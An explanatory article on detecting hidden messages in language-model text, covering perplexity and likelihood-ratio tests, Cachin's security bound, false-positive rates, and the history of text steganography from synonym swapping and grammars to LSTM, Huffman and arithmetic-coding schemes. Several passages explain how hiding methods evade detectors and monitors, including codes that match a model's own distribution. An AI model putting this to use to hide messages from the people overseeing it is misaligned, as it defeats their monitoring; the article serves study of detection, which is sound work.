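# Detecting hidden messages in language model text with perplexity, likelihood and trained classifiers

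## How a probability score can reveal hidden text

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, such as a photograph, a sound recording or a page of prose. It conceals the existence of the message, whereas encryption only makes the message unreadable. Steganalysis is the task of deciding whether an object, here a text, carries a hidden message. Language models have made it possible to hide much more information in text than before. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 148 methods of hiding messages in text and 60 methods of detecting them.

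The contest between hiding and detecting messages is usually described with the "prisoners' problem", which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons published in 1984. Two accomplices in separate cells can write to each other only through the warden's agents. The warden allows the letters because he hopes to slip in a forgery, but he reads every word, so the prisoners have to plan their escape in letters that look innocent. Simmons's solution hid the message in the authentication data, which proves who wrote a letter, and left the wording unchanged. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains the simplest case, in which every letter has two valid encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text, and the sender's choice between them gives the receiver one bit. The warden decrypts the letter, finds the text he expected, and misses the bit. A message can be hidden in language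 in the same way, because several words would often fit and the writer's choice among them can carry information.

Cover text is text as its source would normally produce it, with no hidden message, and stego text is text that carries one. The payload is the hidden message, measured in bits, and the embedding rate is the number of payload bits per token or word. The generator is the language model that writes the text being examined. The reference model is the language model the detector uses to score that text, which may or may not be the generator.

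### Measuring surprise

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ..." is likely to continue with "blue", "green" or "clear", but not with "refrigerator". To write, a program draws one token at random from the distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats.

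The same probabilities can score a text that already exists. Suppose the model reads the four-token sentence "The pond is clear" and gives "The" a probability of 1/4 as the first token, "pond" 1/128 after "The", "is" 1/4 after that, and "clear" 1/2. Minus the base-2 logarithm of each probability measures how surprising the token was in bits, which gives 2, 7, 2 and 1. The total is 12 bits, and the average, called the log-loss, is 3 bits per token. Perplexity is 2 raised to the log-loss, here 2³ = 8, which means the text was as surprising on average as if each token had been picked from 8 equally likely options. Ending the sentence in "green" would also look normal to a reader, but if the model gives "green" a probability of 1/8, the last token measures 3 bits, the log-loss rises to 3.5 bits and the perplexity rises to about 11.3.

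A single unlikely word proves little, since ordinary text contains unlikely words too. Detection depends on how often they occur. Suppose the generator allows only four words after "The pond is", with the probabilities in the table below, and a sender uses this position to carry payload. Senders usually encrypt the payload first, so its bits look random. The table compares ordinary sampling with three codes the sender might use.

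| Next word | Ordinary probability | Surprise (bits) | Equal-length code | Three-word code | Matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 1/2 | 1 | 00, used 1/4 of the time | 0, used 1/2 | 0, used 1/2 |
| blue | 1/4 | 2 | 01, used 1/4 | 10, used 1/4 | 10, used 1/4 |
| green | 1/8 | 3 | 10, used 1/4 | 11, used 1/4 | 110, used 1/8 |
| still | 1/8 | 3 | 11, used 1/4 | never used | 111, used 1/8 |
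| Average payload (bits) | none | | 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Average log-loss (bits) | 1.75 | | 2.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

The entropy of a distribution is its expected log-loss on its own samples, which is 1.75 bits for the ordinary distribution here. Entropy is also the maximum payload that sampling from the distribution can carry. The equal-length code exceeds this limit by carrying 2 bits, but only because it uses "green" and "still" twice as often as the generator would.

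Cross-entropy is the average log-loss when the text comes from one distribution and the probabilities from another. Scored by the generator, words from the equal-length code cost 2.25 bits on average. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between two distributions P and Q is the expected logarithm of their ratio:

$$D(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

KL divergence equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of P. For the equal-length code, this is 2.25 − 2 = 0.25 bits per position, or half of the 0.5-bit rise in log-loss. The other half comes from the stego text being more random than the cover text. KL divergence generally depends on the order of the two distributions, though both orders happen to give 0.25 here.

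Radvand, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2025) proved in *Zero-Shot Statistical Tests for LLM-Generated Text Detection using Finite Sample Concentration Inequalities* that when a model scores text it wrote itself, the log-loss approaches the model's average entropy along that text. The chance of a deviation of a given size from that average shrinks exponentially with length. If something else wrote the text, the log-loss approaches the cross-entropy instead. A detector with access to the model can therefore compare the measured log-loss with the value expected if the model wrote the text, and this comparison becomes more reliable as the text gets longer.

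A probability score can reveal hidden text only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often tokens occur. Among all the tokens to which a calibrated model gives a probability of 1/4, about a quarter should turn up. A generator is calibrated by construction on text it samples without a hidden message. Another reference model may not be, and its errors can look like a hidden message or mask one.

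### The best possible test

Suppose the detector knows exactly how likely any given text is as cover text and as stego text. It could still use many different rules to flag texts. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), the statisticians Neyman and Pearson worked out which rule is best.

They started from the fact that a test can go wrong in two ways. In the present setting it can flag a cover text, or it can pass a stego text. Making the first error rare is easy, since a detector that flags almost nothing will almost never flag wrongly. The useful question is which rule, among all those with the same rate of false alarms, catches the most stego text. Neyman and Pearson's answer is to compute the ratio

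$$\frac{P_{\text{stego}}(\text{text})}{P_{\text{cover}}(\text{text})}$$

and flag every text for which it exceeds a fixed threshold. This is the likelihood-ratio test.

The ratio test catches at least as much stego text as any other rule with the same false alarm rate. Setting aside the texts that both rules flag leaves one group flagged only by the ratio test and a second flagged only by the other rule. Cover text is equally likely to fall in either group, because the false alarm rates match. But every text in the first group has a ratio above the threshold, and every text in the second has a ratio at or below it, so stego text is at least as likely to fall in the first group as in the second.

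The ratio is easy to compute with a language model because the probability of a text is a product over its tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum. In the pond example with the equal-length code, each "clear" subtracts one bit of evidence, each "blue" adds nothing, and each "green" or "still" adds one bit. Stego text gains a quarter of a bit per position on average, and cover text loses a quarter. KL divergence measures this average rate at which evidence builds up. Over 40 such positions, the stego total averages +10 bits, a ratio of about a thousand to one, and the cover total averages −10. The totals vary by about 5 bits either way, so the two groups are fairly well separated.

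Radvand and colleagues analyse a version of this test for deciding which of two known language models wrote a text. It scores the text with both models and picks the one with the lower log-loss. If the average KL divergence between the models along the text stays above some minimum, and neither model assigns extremely small non-zero probabilities, both error rates fall exponentially with the number of tokens. A detector that knows the stego distribution could use the same procedure to decide whether the generator was sampling normally or carrying a payload.

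The guarantee of a single best test applies only when the hypotheses are simple. Neyman and Pearson call a hypothesis simple if it fixes the probability of every possible observation, and composite if it leaves something open. The hypothesis that a text carries a payload under the equal-length code is simple, but the hypothesis that it carries a payload under some unspecified code is composite, so there may be no single best test for it. In their example, which tests whether an average has a stated value, the best rule is to reject on high readings if the true average could only be higher, and on low readings if it could only be lower. If it could be either, no rule is best against both. Perplexity has the same problem because a payload can move the log-loss in either direction. The equal-length code raises it from 1.75 to 2.25 bits, but a sender who used only "clear" and "blue", encoding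 one bit per choice, would lower it to 1.5.

### Cachin's limit on any detector

No detector can do better than the likelihood-ratio test, and in 1998 Christian Cachin analysed how well that test can do by treating the warden's task as a choice between two hypotheses. He defined the security of a hiding method as the KL divergence between the cover and stego distributions, D(P_cover‖P_stego), a definition that Yan and colleagues set out alongside later ones. When the divergence is zero, the two distributions are identical, the method is perfectly secure, and every detector can only guess. The matched code in the table achieves this. It gives "clear" a one-bit codeword, "blue" a two-bit codeword and the two rarer words three bits each, so random payload bits reproduce the generator's own frequencies while carrying an average of 1.75 bits per position. Real next-token probabilities are almost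 never exact powers of one half, so this is hard to achieve with an actual model.

For divergences above zero, Cachin proved a bound on the errors. Let α be the share of cover texts that the detector flags and β the share of stego texts that it misses. Then

$$\alpha\log_2\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha)\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \;\le\; D(P_{\text{cover}}\|P_{\text{stego}})$$

The left side is the KL divergence between the detector's yes-or-no answers on cover text and on stego text. Reducing each text to a yes or no cannot increase the divergence between the two kinds of text. If the detector never raises a false alarm, the bound implies that it must miss at least a fraction 2^(−D) of the stego texts.

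If a detector may wrongly flag 1% of cover texts and the divergence over the whole text is 0.01 bits, it can catch at most about 2.7% of stego texts. That limit rises to about 10% at 0.1 bits and about 53% at 1 bit. Even the best test can fall well short of the limit. At a single position in the pond example, the divergence of 0.25 bits gives a limit of about 19%, but the likelihood-ratio test catches only 2% at the same 1% false alarm rate.

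The divergence in the bound is measured over everything the detector sees. A method that leaks 0.01 bits per token leaks a full bit in a hundred tokens, so calling it "0.01-secure" is not very informative without a length. Song, Kong and You criticize Cachin's definition on these grounds in *The Study of Security in Steganography Based on K-L Divergence*, arguing that sample size and the number of values each observation can take also have a large effect on security. Another line of work, starting in 2002, requires only that no efficient program can tell the two kinds of text apart, which is weaker than requiring identical distributions.

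### What a detector usually has

In practice, a detector usually has one reference model and a collection of ordinary text, but no model of stego text. It scores the ordinary text, sets a threshold that few of those texts cross, and flags any later text that crosses it. This tests whether a text is unusual for cover text, which differs from the likelihood-ratio test even when the reference model is the generator itself.

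The pond example shows how far perplexity can fall short of the ideal test. The equal-length code uses all four words equally often, so the log-ratio at each position is the word's surprise minus 2 bits, and perplexity ranks texts exactly as the ideal test would. The three-word code never uses "still" and uses "green" twice as often instead. The generator gives these two words the same probability, so averaging the surprise discards the difference between them. Stego and cover text then have identical distributions of log-loss, and no threshold on perplexity does better than guessing. The ideal test can still separate them, because a single "still" proves that a text does not come from the code. Only about 0.5% of cover texts would go 40 such positions without one, so a detector that flagged every text lacking the word would catch all the stego text with very few false alarms.

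The threshold affects both the false positive rate, which is the share of cover texts wrongly flagged (α in Cachin's bound), and the share of hidden messages missed. Neyman and Pearson compared choosing a threshold to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner. Mathematics can be used to control both risks, but someone still has to decide whether convicting the innocent or acquitting the guilty is worse.

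When a detector monitors text, false alarms usually outnumber correct flags because hidden messages are presumably rare. Suppose one text in a thousand contains a hidden message, and a detector catches half of those at a 1% false positive rate. Among 100,000 texts, it flags 50 that contain hidden messages and 999 that don't, so about one flag in 21 is correct. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, cite research on the same effect in network intrusion alarms, and ask that evaluations report the false positive rate on clean text at the threshold in use.

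Many papers instead report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of stego texts caught against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a random stego text scores as more suspicious than a random cover text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it averages over thresholds nobody would use. For example, one detector might rank 60% of stego texts above every cover text and scatter the rest at random, while another spreads all stego texts evenly among the most suspicious 40% of cover texts. Both have an AUC of 0.8, but at a 1% false positive rate the first catches about 60% of stego texts and the second 2.5%.

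Real methods can also differ a good deal at low false positive rates. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) compares detectors of watermarks, which are statistical marks that a model's operator deliberately adds to its output. After one round of paraphrasing, the new method detected 84% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate, while a standard score detected 42%. According to *NormDetect* (2026), benchmarks for machine-written text that fix the false positive rate usually set it between 1% and 5%.

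Even a carefully set threshold holds only for the kind of text that went into setting it. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out what happens when the length changes. A log-loss is an average, and averages over fewer tokens scatter more. If the mean score stays put, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate at length n₀ has, at length n, a rate of

$$1-\Phi\!\left(2.326\sqrt{n/n_0}\right)$$

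where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At half the length that is 5.0%, and at a quarter of it 12.2%. They then tried three real scores for telling human from machine text, with thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate on 200-token passages. For Binoculars, a score that compares the perplexities of two models, the rate on 10-token passages was 29.4%. For plain log-likelihood under GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, it was 1.0%, because the mean score also drifts as passages get shorter, and there the price was missed detections.

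The false positive rate also varies with subject matter. With one log-likelihood threshold set on a mixture of sources at 50 tokens, the rate was 13.2% on Wikipedia and 0.8% on AG News, a collection of news items. Janga and Zhan recommend a separate threshold for each text length. This brought the average rate back to 5% for the pooled text, but a group of writers whose text differs from the pool would still need its own threshold. These findings should also apply to steganalysis, since a false positive rate depends only on how cover text scores.

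### Why finding machine-written text is a different task

Those experiments tested whether a human or a machine wrote a text. Steganalysis borrows the same measures and some of the same scores, but the results do not transfer. Tools for detecting machine text rely on language models favouring tokens with high likelihood and low rank, meaning tokens near the top of the model's list, more than people do. If the cover text is ordinary AI output, then cover and stego text both have this property, and a perfect detector of machine writing would flag both.

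In that case, the detector has to compare two outputs of the same model, one of which carries a hidden message. They may differ far less than a model's text differs from a person's. Janga and Zhan show that the number of tokens a test needs grows with the inverse square of the average gap per token, so a gap half as large requires four times as much text, and adjusting the threshold does not help. In their simulation, a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation per token required 298 tokens to catch 80% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate.

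The two tasks also differ in what the detector doesn't know. Someone looking for machine writing may have the model but has no exact distribution for human prose, whereas someone looking for payloads in a known model's output can, in principle, know the cover distribution exactly but lacks the stego distribution. The tasks overlap when the cover text is human writing, for instance if a spy posts model-written stego text on a forum where people write their own posts. In that case, evidence that a machine wrote a post is some evidence that it contains a hidden message, though a machine may have written it for innocent reasons.

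Dimgba and Williams show how badly a detector can do when it scores a model's text using other models. They hid messages in answers from two 7-billion-parameter models by swapping synonyms, and built a detector from 17 features, including perplexities under two smaller reference models. Rewriting every answer blocked full recovery of 103 of the 104 hidden messages. Rewriting only the answers that the detector flagged, at a threshold chosen to keep false alarms near 1%, blocked full recovery of only one. A more sensitive threshold blocked more messages, but the system then also rewrote 35 of 104 clean answers.

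## Word statistics and the first perplexity tests, 1992–2016

Synonym swapping, which Dimgba and Williams tried to detect in 2026, goes back to the 1990s. No language model could write a convincing page then, so senders either used a program to build sentences from rules or edited existing text. Both approaches changed the statistics of the language, and the first detectors measured these changes with word counts and small language models.

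### Text built from grammars and templates

In 1992 Peter Wayner published his mimic functions, which generate text from a grammar whose rules have probabilities. Each rule has a codeword, with shorter codewords for more probable rules, and the program applies the rule whose codeword matches the next bits of the payload. Taskiran, Topkara and colleagues give an example with the payload 1011001 in *Attacks on Lexical Natural Language Steganography Systems*. The first bit, 1, selects one of two sentence forms. The next bit, 0, selects the subject "Everybody", then 110 selects "wants" and 01 selects "apples". The receiver parses "Everybody wants apples." with the same grammar to recover the bits.

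The four choices have probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4, so the grammar produces this sentence once in 128 times, and the sentence carries 7 bits. As with the matched code in the pond example, the stego text has the same distribution as the grammar's ordinary output. But people don't use the grammar to write their ordinary letters. Taskiran and colleagues note that it is very hard to write a grammar that captures even a narrow domain of language, and that the output tends to be ungrammatical nonsense, which is safe only where no human reads it. Bihani and Rayz (2021) point out in *On Information Hiding in Natural Language Systems* that the sentences also repeat unless the grammar is huge.

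NICETEXT, which Mark Chapman and George Davida published in 1997, hides a payload in text using a dictionary and a style template. One version of the dictionary sorted more than 200,000 words into more than 6,000 types. The template, learned from a source such as Aesop's Fables or the minutes of the Federal Reserve Board, sets the order of the types, and the payload bits determine which word of each type appears. If the male names are Ned (0) and Tom (1) and the female names are Jody (0) and Tracy (1), the template male-male-female turns the payload 011 into "ned tom tracy". The sequence of word types looks natural, but each word is chosen without regard to its neighbours.

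Most of the early tests also include two other generators. TEXTO slots coded words into ready-made sentence patterns, and a Markov-chain program chooses each word from those that tend to follow the previous one. In *Applying statistical methods to text steganography*, Nechta and Fionov (2011) describe the output of all three programs as natural-looking but usually meaningless.

### Edited and translated text

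Hiding a message by editing an existing text keeps most of the text natural. In *Lexical Steganography*, Winstein released the program Tyrannosaurus Lex, or T-Lex, alongside a 1998 paper. The program replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups English words by meaning. Many words have several meanings, so T-Lex uses only words that share all their synonym sets and can therefore replace each other in any sense. About 30% of WordNet's 70,803 single-word entries qualify, in sets that average 2.56 words.

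*Detection of Steganographic Techniques on Twitter* (Wilson, Blunsom and Ker, 2015) puts the hidden payload at only about 0.1 bits per sentence. The word swaps can still be obvious, because synonyms don't fit equally well in every context. When Taskiran and colleagues ran T-Lex on *Pride and Prejudice*, "soon afterwards dispatched" became "soon subsequently dispatched", and "say nothing of the bad" became "say nada of the bad".

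Translation-based hiding, which Christian Grothoff and colleagues introduced in 2005, makes such oddities less suspicious, because readers expect machine translations to be clumsy. The sender runs a foreign text through several translation programs and picks, for each sentence, a version whose code matches the next part of the hidden message. But Chang and Clark (2014), in *Practical Linguistic Steganography using Contextual Synonym Substitution*, explain that combining output from several programs can reveal that the text hides a message, for example through an uneven share of common words.

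### One swap under an n-gram model

The detectors of this period scored text with n-gram models, which estimate the probability of a word from the n−1 words before it. A trigram model uses the previous two words. In its simplest form, it divides the number of times the word followed those two in a training collection by the number of times the two occurred. But most possible three-word sequences never occur in any collection, and a sentence containing just one of them would have a probability of zero and an infinite perplexity.

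Smoothing repairs this. One part of it, discounting, shaves the counts of sequences that did occur. The Good–Turing rule replaces a count r with

$$r^* = (r+1)\,\frac{N_{r+1}}{N_r}$$

where N_r is the number of different sequences that occurred r times. If 1,000 trigrams occurred once and 300 occurred twice, each trigram in the first group counts as 0.6. Back-off then hands the freed probability to unseen sequences. If the trigram is missing, the model uses the last two words of it, and if that pair is missing too, it uses the frequency of the single word, scaled down each time.

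Taskiran and colleagues give a trigram model's scores for a football report in which a player "scored from a header in the 80th minute, four transactions after coming on". The original almost certainly read "four minutes", since WordNet lists the two words as synonyms for the record of a meeting. If the sender's dictionary codes "minutes" as 0 and "transactions" as 1, choosing between them carries one bit.

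The model had no count for "four transactions", so it backed off to the single word and gave "transactions" a probability of about 1 in 230,000, or 17.8 bits of surprise. It had no count for "transactions after" either, so "after" added another 9.7 bits. If the original words had probabilities of 1/64 and 1/16, a total of 10 bits, and the rest of the sentence scored the same, the swap that hides one bit of payload adds 17.5 bits of surprise. This makes the sentence about 180,000 times less probable. Over the 16 tokens that the model scored, the log-loss rises from about 8.1 to 9.2 bits per token and the perplexity from about 270 to 570.

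Ordinary news contains many improbable words, which makes the swap harder to detect. In the same sentence, the model assigned "80th" 20.9 bits of surprisal, more than the swapped word, and the player's name was not in its vocabulary. A longer text also dilutes the swap. Over 400 words, an extra 17.5 bits raises the log-loss by only 0.04 bits per word.

### The first perplexity tests

In 2006, Taskiran and colleagues published what they believed was the first statistical attack on hidden messages in text. They took 40,000 sentences from the Reuters news archive and trained eight trigram models on 30,000 of them. The models differed in settings such as whether they kept sequences that had occurred only once. They then used T-Lex to hide a message in the other 10,000 sentences, which changed 1,169 of them. For each sentence, the detector recorded figures from all eight models, including the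 number of unknown words, the longest and shortest matching sequences, the highest and lowest word probabilities and the probability of the whole sentence. The researchers used these figures from 500 changed and 500 unchanged sentences to train a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary that best separates two groups of examples.

On the remaining sentences, the detector caught 84.9% of the changed ones but classified only 38.6% of the unchanged ones correctly, a false positive rate of 61.4%. (Nechta and Fionov's survey mistakenly gives 38.6% as the false positive rate.) The detector flagged about 568 of 669 changed sentences and about 5,115 of 8,331 unchanged ones. One flag in ten was correct, compared with about one in thirteen if sentences had been picked at random. Taskiran and colleagues expected much better results from judging several consecutive sentences together,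 and proposed a second classifier for whole texts.

Generated text was far easier to detect. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2008), in *Linguistic steganography detection based on perplexity*, tested NICETEXT output and reported over 99% accuracy on texts longer than 400 bytes (roughly 70 English words) and over 85% on single sentences. T-Lex was harder to detect mostly because it altered only about one sentence in nine and usually left most of that sentence unchanged. In NICETEXT, the payload determines word choices throughout the text, so surprise accumulates with almost every word.

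A year later, *Linguistic steganography detection algorithm using statistical language model* (Meng, Hang and colleagues, 2009) extended the approach to NICETEXT, TEXTO and Markov-chain text together. Accuracy was 93.9% on 2-kilobyte segments and 96.3% on 5-kilobyte segments.

These accuracies combine false positives with missed messages. If half the test texts are stego text, 99% accuracy means the two error rates add up to 2%, so the false positive rate could be anywhere from zero to 2%. That difference matters a great deal when stego text is rare.

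Nechta and Fionov describe a related test that needs no explicit language model. The detector appends the suspect text to a known cover text and to a known stego text, then compresses both files. Compression takes fewer bytes when patterns repeat, so the suspect text adds less to the file it more closely resembles. The added length is a rough log-loss. Against TEXTO, this test reached 99.98% accuracy on texts of more than 400 bytes. For Markov-chain text, a different detector, based on features such as word length and letter frequencies, reached only about 84% on its shortest segments and needed 5 kilobytes to pass 99%. The comparison is rough because the detectors differ, but a generator that copies real word-to-word frequencies should be harder to detect than one that fills in templates.

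### Counting words instead of scoring sentences

Several tests measured how words were distributed through a text instead of how probable its sentences were. *A statistical algorithm for linguistic steganography detection based on distribution of words* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2008) tested the same three generators at five text lengths. Accuracy was 87.4% on 5-kilobyte segments, 95.5% on 10 kilobytes and 99.6% on 40 kilobytes. The language-model detector of 2009 did better with 2 kilobytes than this test did with 5. Word counts discard most of the information in word order, so a detector that relies on them needs more text to reach the same certainty. *Linguistic steganography detection using statistical characteristics of correlations between words* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2008) presented a companion method that kept some of that information by measuring how common words from a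 fixed list occur in relation to one another. It classified 97.2% of segments correctly.

Synonym substitution needed a more specific test, because it leaves most words unchanged. In *Linguistic steganalysis using the features derived from synonym frequency*, Xiang, Sun and colleagues (2012) used the fact that writers strongly prefer some synonyms to others, while synonyms chosen to encode a random payload don't follow those preferences. They ranked the words in each synonym set by their frequency in a 100-million-word collection of British English. Then they measured the gap between the most common word's share and each rarer word's share across all sets of the same size in a text.

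Suppose a fraction r of the synonyms in a text carry payload. The other synonyms keep their natural frequencies, and the payload spreads its own choices evenly over each set, which adds nothing to the gap. So

$$\text{gap}_{\text{stego}} = (1-r)\,\text{gap}_{\text{cover}}$$

If writers normally choose the more common word of a synonym pair 80% of the time, the gap between the two words' shares is 60 percentage points. The gap shrinks to 45 points when a quarter of the synonym choices encode a hidden message, and to zero when all of them do.

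Xiang and colleagues trained a support vector machine on six such gaps and tested it on 5,622 texts, from single chapters to whole books, and on versions of those texts with hidden messages. The table shows the AUC for detecting messages hidden with T-Lex. The last column gives results for an earlier test by Gang Luo and colleagues, which relied on writers tending to stick with one synonym, whereas hiding a message causes frequent switches between synonyms.

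| Synonyms carrying payload | Frequency test, sender's dictionary | Frequency test, different dictionary | Switching test, sender's dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.860 |
| 75% | 0.997 | 0.969 | 0.855 |
| 50% | 0.975 | 0.902 | 0.812 |
| 25% | 0.845 | 0.742 | 0.711 |

The different dictionary lacked more than half of the sender's words, so the detector missed many swaps and counted some irrelevant words as synonyms. The detector still worked well when most synonyms carried payload. A sender could also weaken the test by giving common synonyms shorter codes, so a random payload picks them more often. When a quarter of the synonyms carried payload, one such scheme lowered the AUC to 0.789 if the detector used the sender's dictionary and 0.650 if it used the different one.

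Sampling error explains much of the drop in detection accuracy when fewer words are changed, and it also explains why short texts are hard. In the 80–20 example, hiding a payload in a quarter of the synonyms lowers the common word's share from 80% to 72.5%. Chance alone moves that share by about 4 points either way among 100 synonyms, and by about 8 points among 25, slightly more than the shift itself. A payload in every synonym lowers the share to 50%, which would usually be detectable even among 25. Authors also differ in their word habits, which makes detection harder.

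On 1,000 of the smaller files with a quarter of the synonyms in use, the frequency test had an AUC of 0.807, compared with 0.676 for a test based on each synonym's context. The context test came from *Steganalysis of synonym-substitution based natural language watermarking* (2009), which used Google queries to measure how well each synonym fit the words around it and reported 90.0% accuracy in its original evaluation. Xiang and colleagues argue that the context test did worse because its scores varied too much from one synonym set to another, which made even cover texts look unlike each other.

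A detector for translation-based hiding has to distinguish stego text from ordinary machine translation, or it would flag every honest user of a translation program. Meng, Hang and colleagues (2009), in *Attacks on translation based steganography*, built a test that separated stego text from both machine translations and human prose, with over 92% accuracy on texts longer than 60 sentences. In a follow-up, *STBS*, Meng, Hang and colleagues (2010) identified a shortage of high-frequency words as one trace of hiding and trained a classifier on 12 features sensitive to it. Later translation methods drew all their candidate sentences from a single program, which makes the alternatives more alike.

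### Why the detectors were ahead

The early embedders all used a poorer model of language than the detectors did. Mimic functions produced text that fit a model in which a grammar generates English, and T-Lex produced text that fit one in which all synonyms are equally likely. Detectors used counts from real text, which supplied evidence of a hidden message wherever they described English more accurately than the sender's assumptions did.

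KL divergence measures how much evidence a sender's word choices give a detector. If writers use a pair of synonyms 80–20 and the sender uses them 50–50, a detector with a frequency list gets 0.28 bits of evidence per position. The preference may be much stronger in a particular context. If writers choose "afterwards" over "subsequently" 99% of the time after "soon", the 50–50 sender gives 0.92 bits there to a detector that models context. A sender who adopts the 80–20 split gives the frequency-list detector no evidence, but still gives the context-modeling detector 0.26 bits after "soon". To avoid detection, the sender's model has to capture whatever regularities the detector's model captures.

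Wilson and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They compared T-Lex with their own system, CoverTweet, which hides messages by paraphrasing tweets and uses a language model to rank the paraphrases. For single tweets carrying one bit, their detector had an AUC of 0.667 against T-Lex and 0.551 against a fully automatic CoverTweet. When a person chose the most fluent paraphrase, the AUC was 0.509, barely above guessing. N-gram features also worked better on T-Lex than on CoverTweet, most likely because CoverTweet had already minimized the distortion those features measure.

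### Chang and Clark's context check

Taskiran and colleagues had foreseen that senders might consult a language model before each swap, but thought this would take a lot of computation. Chang and Clark did it with Google's n-gram counts, drawn from more than a trillion words of web text. For each candidate synonym, their program looks up the counts of every two- to five-word sequence that would contain it in the sentence. It adds up the counts for each length, takes the logarithm of each total, and sums the four logarithms, treating the logarithm of zero as zero. It then divides this sum by the highest sum for any candidate.

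When "clever" replaces "bright" in "He was bright and independent and proud", the word sequences containing "clever" have total counts of 302,492 for two words, 8,072 for three, 343 for four and zero for five. The logarithms of the nonzero totals sum to 27.5. If the best candidate's sum is 30, "clever" scores 27.5/30, or 0.92, and passes a threshold of 0.9. The receiver can repeat the calculation without knowing the original word, so both sides agree on which words carry the payload.

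Thirty native speakers rated the naturalness of 60 sentences from a BBC blog on a scale from 1 to 4. The originals averaged 3.67, sentences with about two checked swaps averaged 3.33, and sentences with the same number of random swaps averaged 2.82.

Chang and Clark also applied the high-frequency-word comparison from *STBS* to 1,000 texts of about 20 kilobytes each, in which their system had replaced 152,268 words. The share of frequent words barely changed. The only apparent difference was a slight excess of words in the lowest frequency band, with an average count of 973.8 compared with 961.1 in the cover texts. These results are some evidence that the system is secure, but the comparison ignores context, and Meng and colleagues had designed it for translated text.

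A detector that handled context better would have had errors to detect. Chang and Clark's sample passage, written with a threshold of 0.9, contains "they cost of wider interest to our readers", where "cost" has presumably replaced "were". The pairs "they cost" and "cost of" are both common, and common pairs can outweigh the absence of longer matches. Chang and Clark describe the same flaw with "even", which scores 0.74 as a replacement for "eve" in "on the eve of the wedding".

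Raising the threshold removes more of these errors but also removes usable synonyms, so the text can carry fewer hidden bits. Even at the setting they used for the 1,000 texts, the system hid only about 0.09 bits per 100 bits of text, counting one bit per swap. With Wayner's method, "Everybody wants apples." carries 7 bits in 23 characters, about 40 times as much for its length. Approaching that density in fluent prose required a program that could write the text itself, which neural language models made practical from 2017.

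## Language models that write the hidden-message text, 2017–2020

From 2017, senders used neural language models to generate the stego text, choosing each token according to the payload bits. The receiver runs the same model over the text to get the same probabilities at each step, then works out which bits led to each token. These schemes differ in how they map bits to tokens, and this mapping determines how much evidence each token gives a detector.

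The earlier pond example can show the difference with slightly less convenient probabilities. Suppose that after "The pond is" the generator gives "clear" a probability of 0.5, "blue" 0.25, "green" 0.15 and "still" 0.10. The entropy is 1.743 bits.

### Fixed blocks

Fang, Jaggi and Argyraki (2017), in *Generating Steganographic Text with LSTMs*, used a long short-term memory network, a neural network that processes text word by word and keeps a memory of earlier words. They knew of no earlier system that hid messages in text with a neural network. The sender and receiver split the vocabulary at random into equal bins. With four bins, each bin represents two bits. The next two bits of the hidden message determine the bin, and the network writes the most likely word from it. With the paper's sample key, the message 1000011011 becomes "I am attaching an NDA".

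A random payload selects every bin equally often, whatever probabilities the network assigns. If the four pond words fall in four different bins, the result is the equal-length code from earlier. Each word carries 2 bits, the log-loss rises from 1.743 to 2.265 bits, and the KL divergence of the stego words from the generator is 0.265 bits per token.

With four bins, the system hid about 32 bits in a tweet of average length, compared with 2.8 bits for the best earlier Twitter system. To measure the effect of binning, Fang and colleagues calculated the perplexity of real tweets under the binned network, averaging its probabilities over all possible payloads. Perplexity was 135 with no payload, 191 at one bit per word, 381 at two and 833 at three. Relative to no payload, log-loss rose by about 0.5, 1.5 and 2.6 bits per word. At three bits per word, each word of a real tweet would therefore give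 a detector with a copy of the network an average of 2.6 bits of evidence that the binned version had not written the tweet.

The paper also tested adding the ten most common tokens to every bin, where they carried no payload. This made the tweets more grammatical, but eight bins with these shared tokens hid 1.53 bits per word at a perplexity of 477. Four bins without them hid more and had a lower perplexity. The paper left tests against human judges and detectors for future work.

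### Huffman codes

Fixed blocks are wasteful because they treat likely and unlikely words alike. In *Automatically Generate Steganographic Text Based on Markov Model and Huffman Coding*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2018) attributed the poor quality of earlier generated text to this equal treatment and gave more likely words shorter codes. At each step, their program ranks the possible next words and keeps the top few as a candidate pool. It then builds a Huffman tree by joining the two least likely entries, treating the pair as a single entry, and repeating until all the entries are connected.

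In the pond example, "green" and "still" join first, with a combined probability of 0.25. That pair joins "blue", and those three join "clear", which gives the matched code from the earlier example. The program follows the payload bits down the tree until it reaches a word. The 2018 system took its probabilities from counts of word sequences. *RNN-Stega* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to a recurrent neural network, the same general type as Fang's.

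That code no longer exactly matches the new probabilities. "Clear" and "blue" keep their natural frequencies, but "green" and "still" each appear 12.5% of the time instead of 15% and 10%. The payload averages 1.75 bits per token, slightly more than the generator's entropy. The log-loss is 1.757 bits per token, and the divergence is only 0.007.

### Arithmetic coding

Huffman coding has to give each word a whole number of bits. Arithmetic coding avoids this by treating the payload as one number between 0 and 1. *Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Ziegler, Deng and Rush, 2019) combined arithmetic coding with the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

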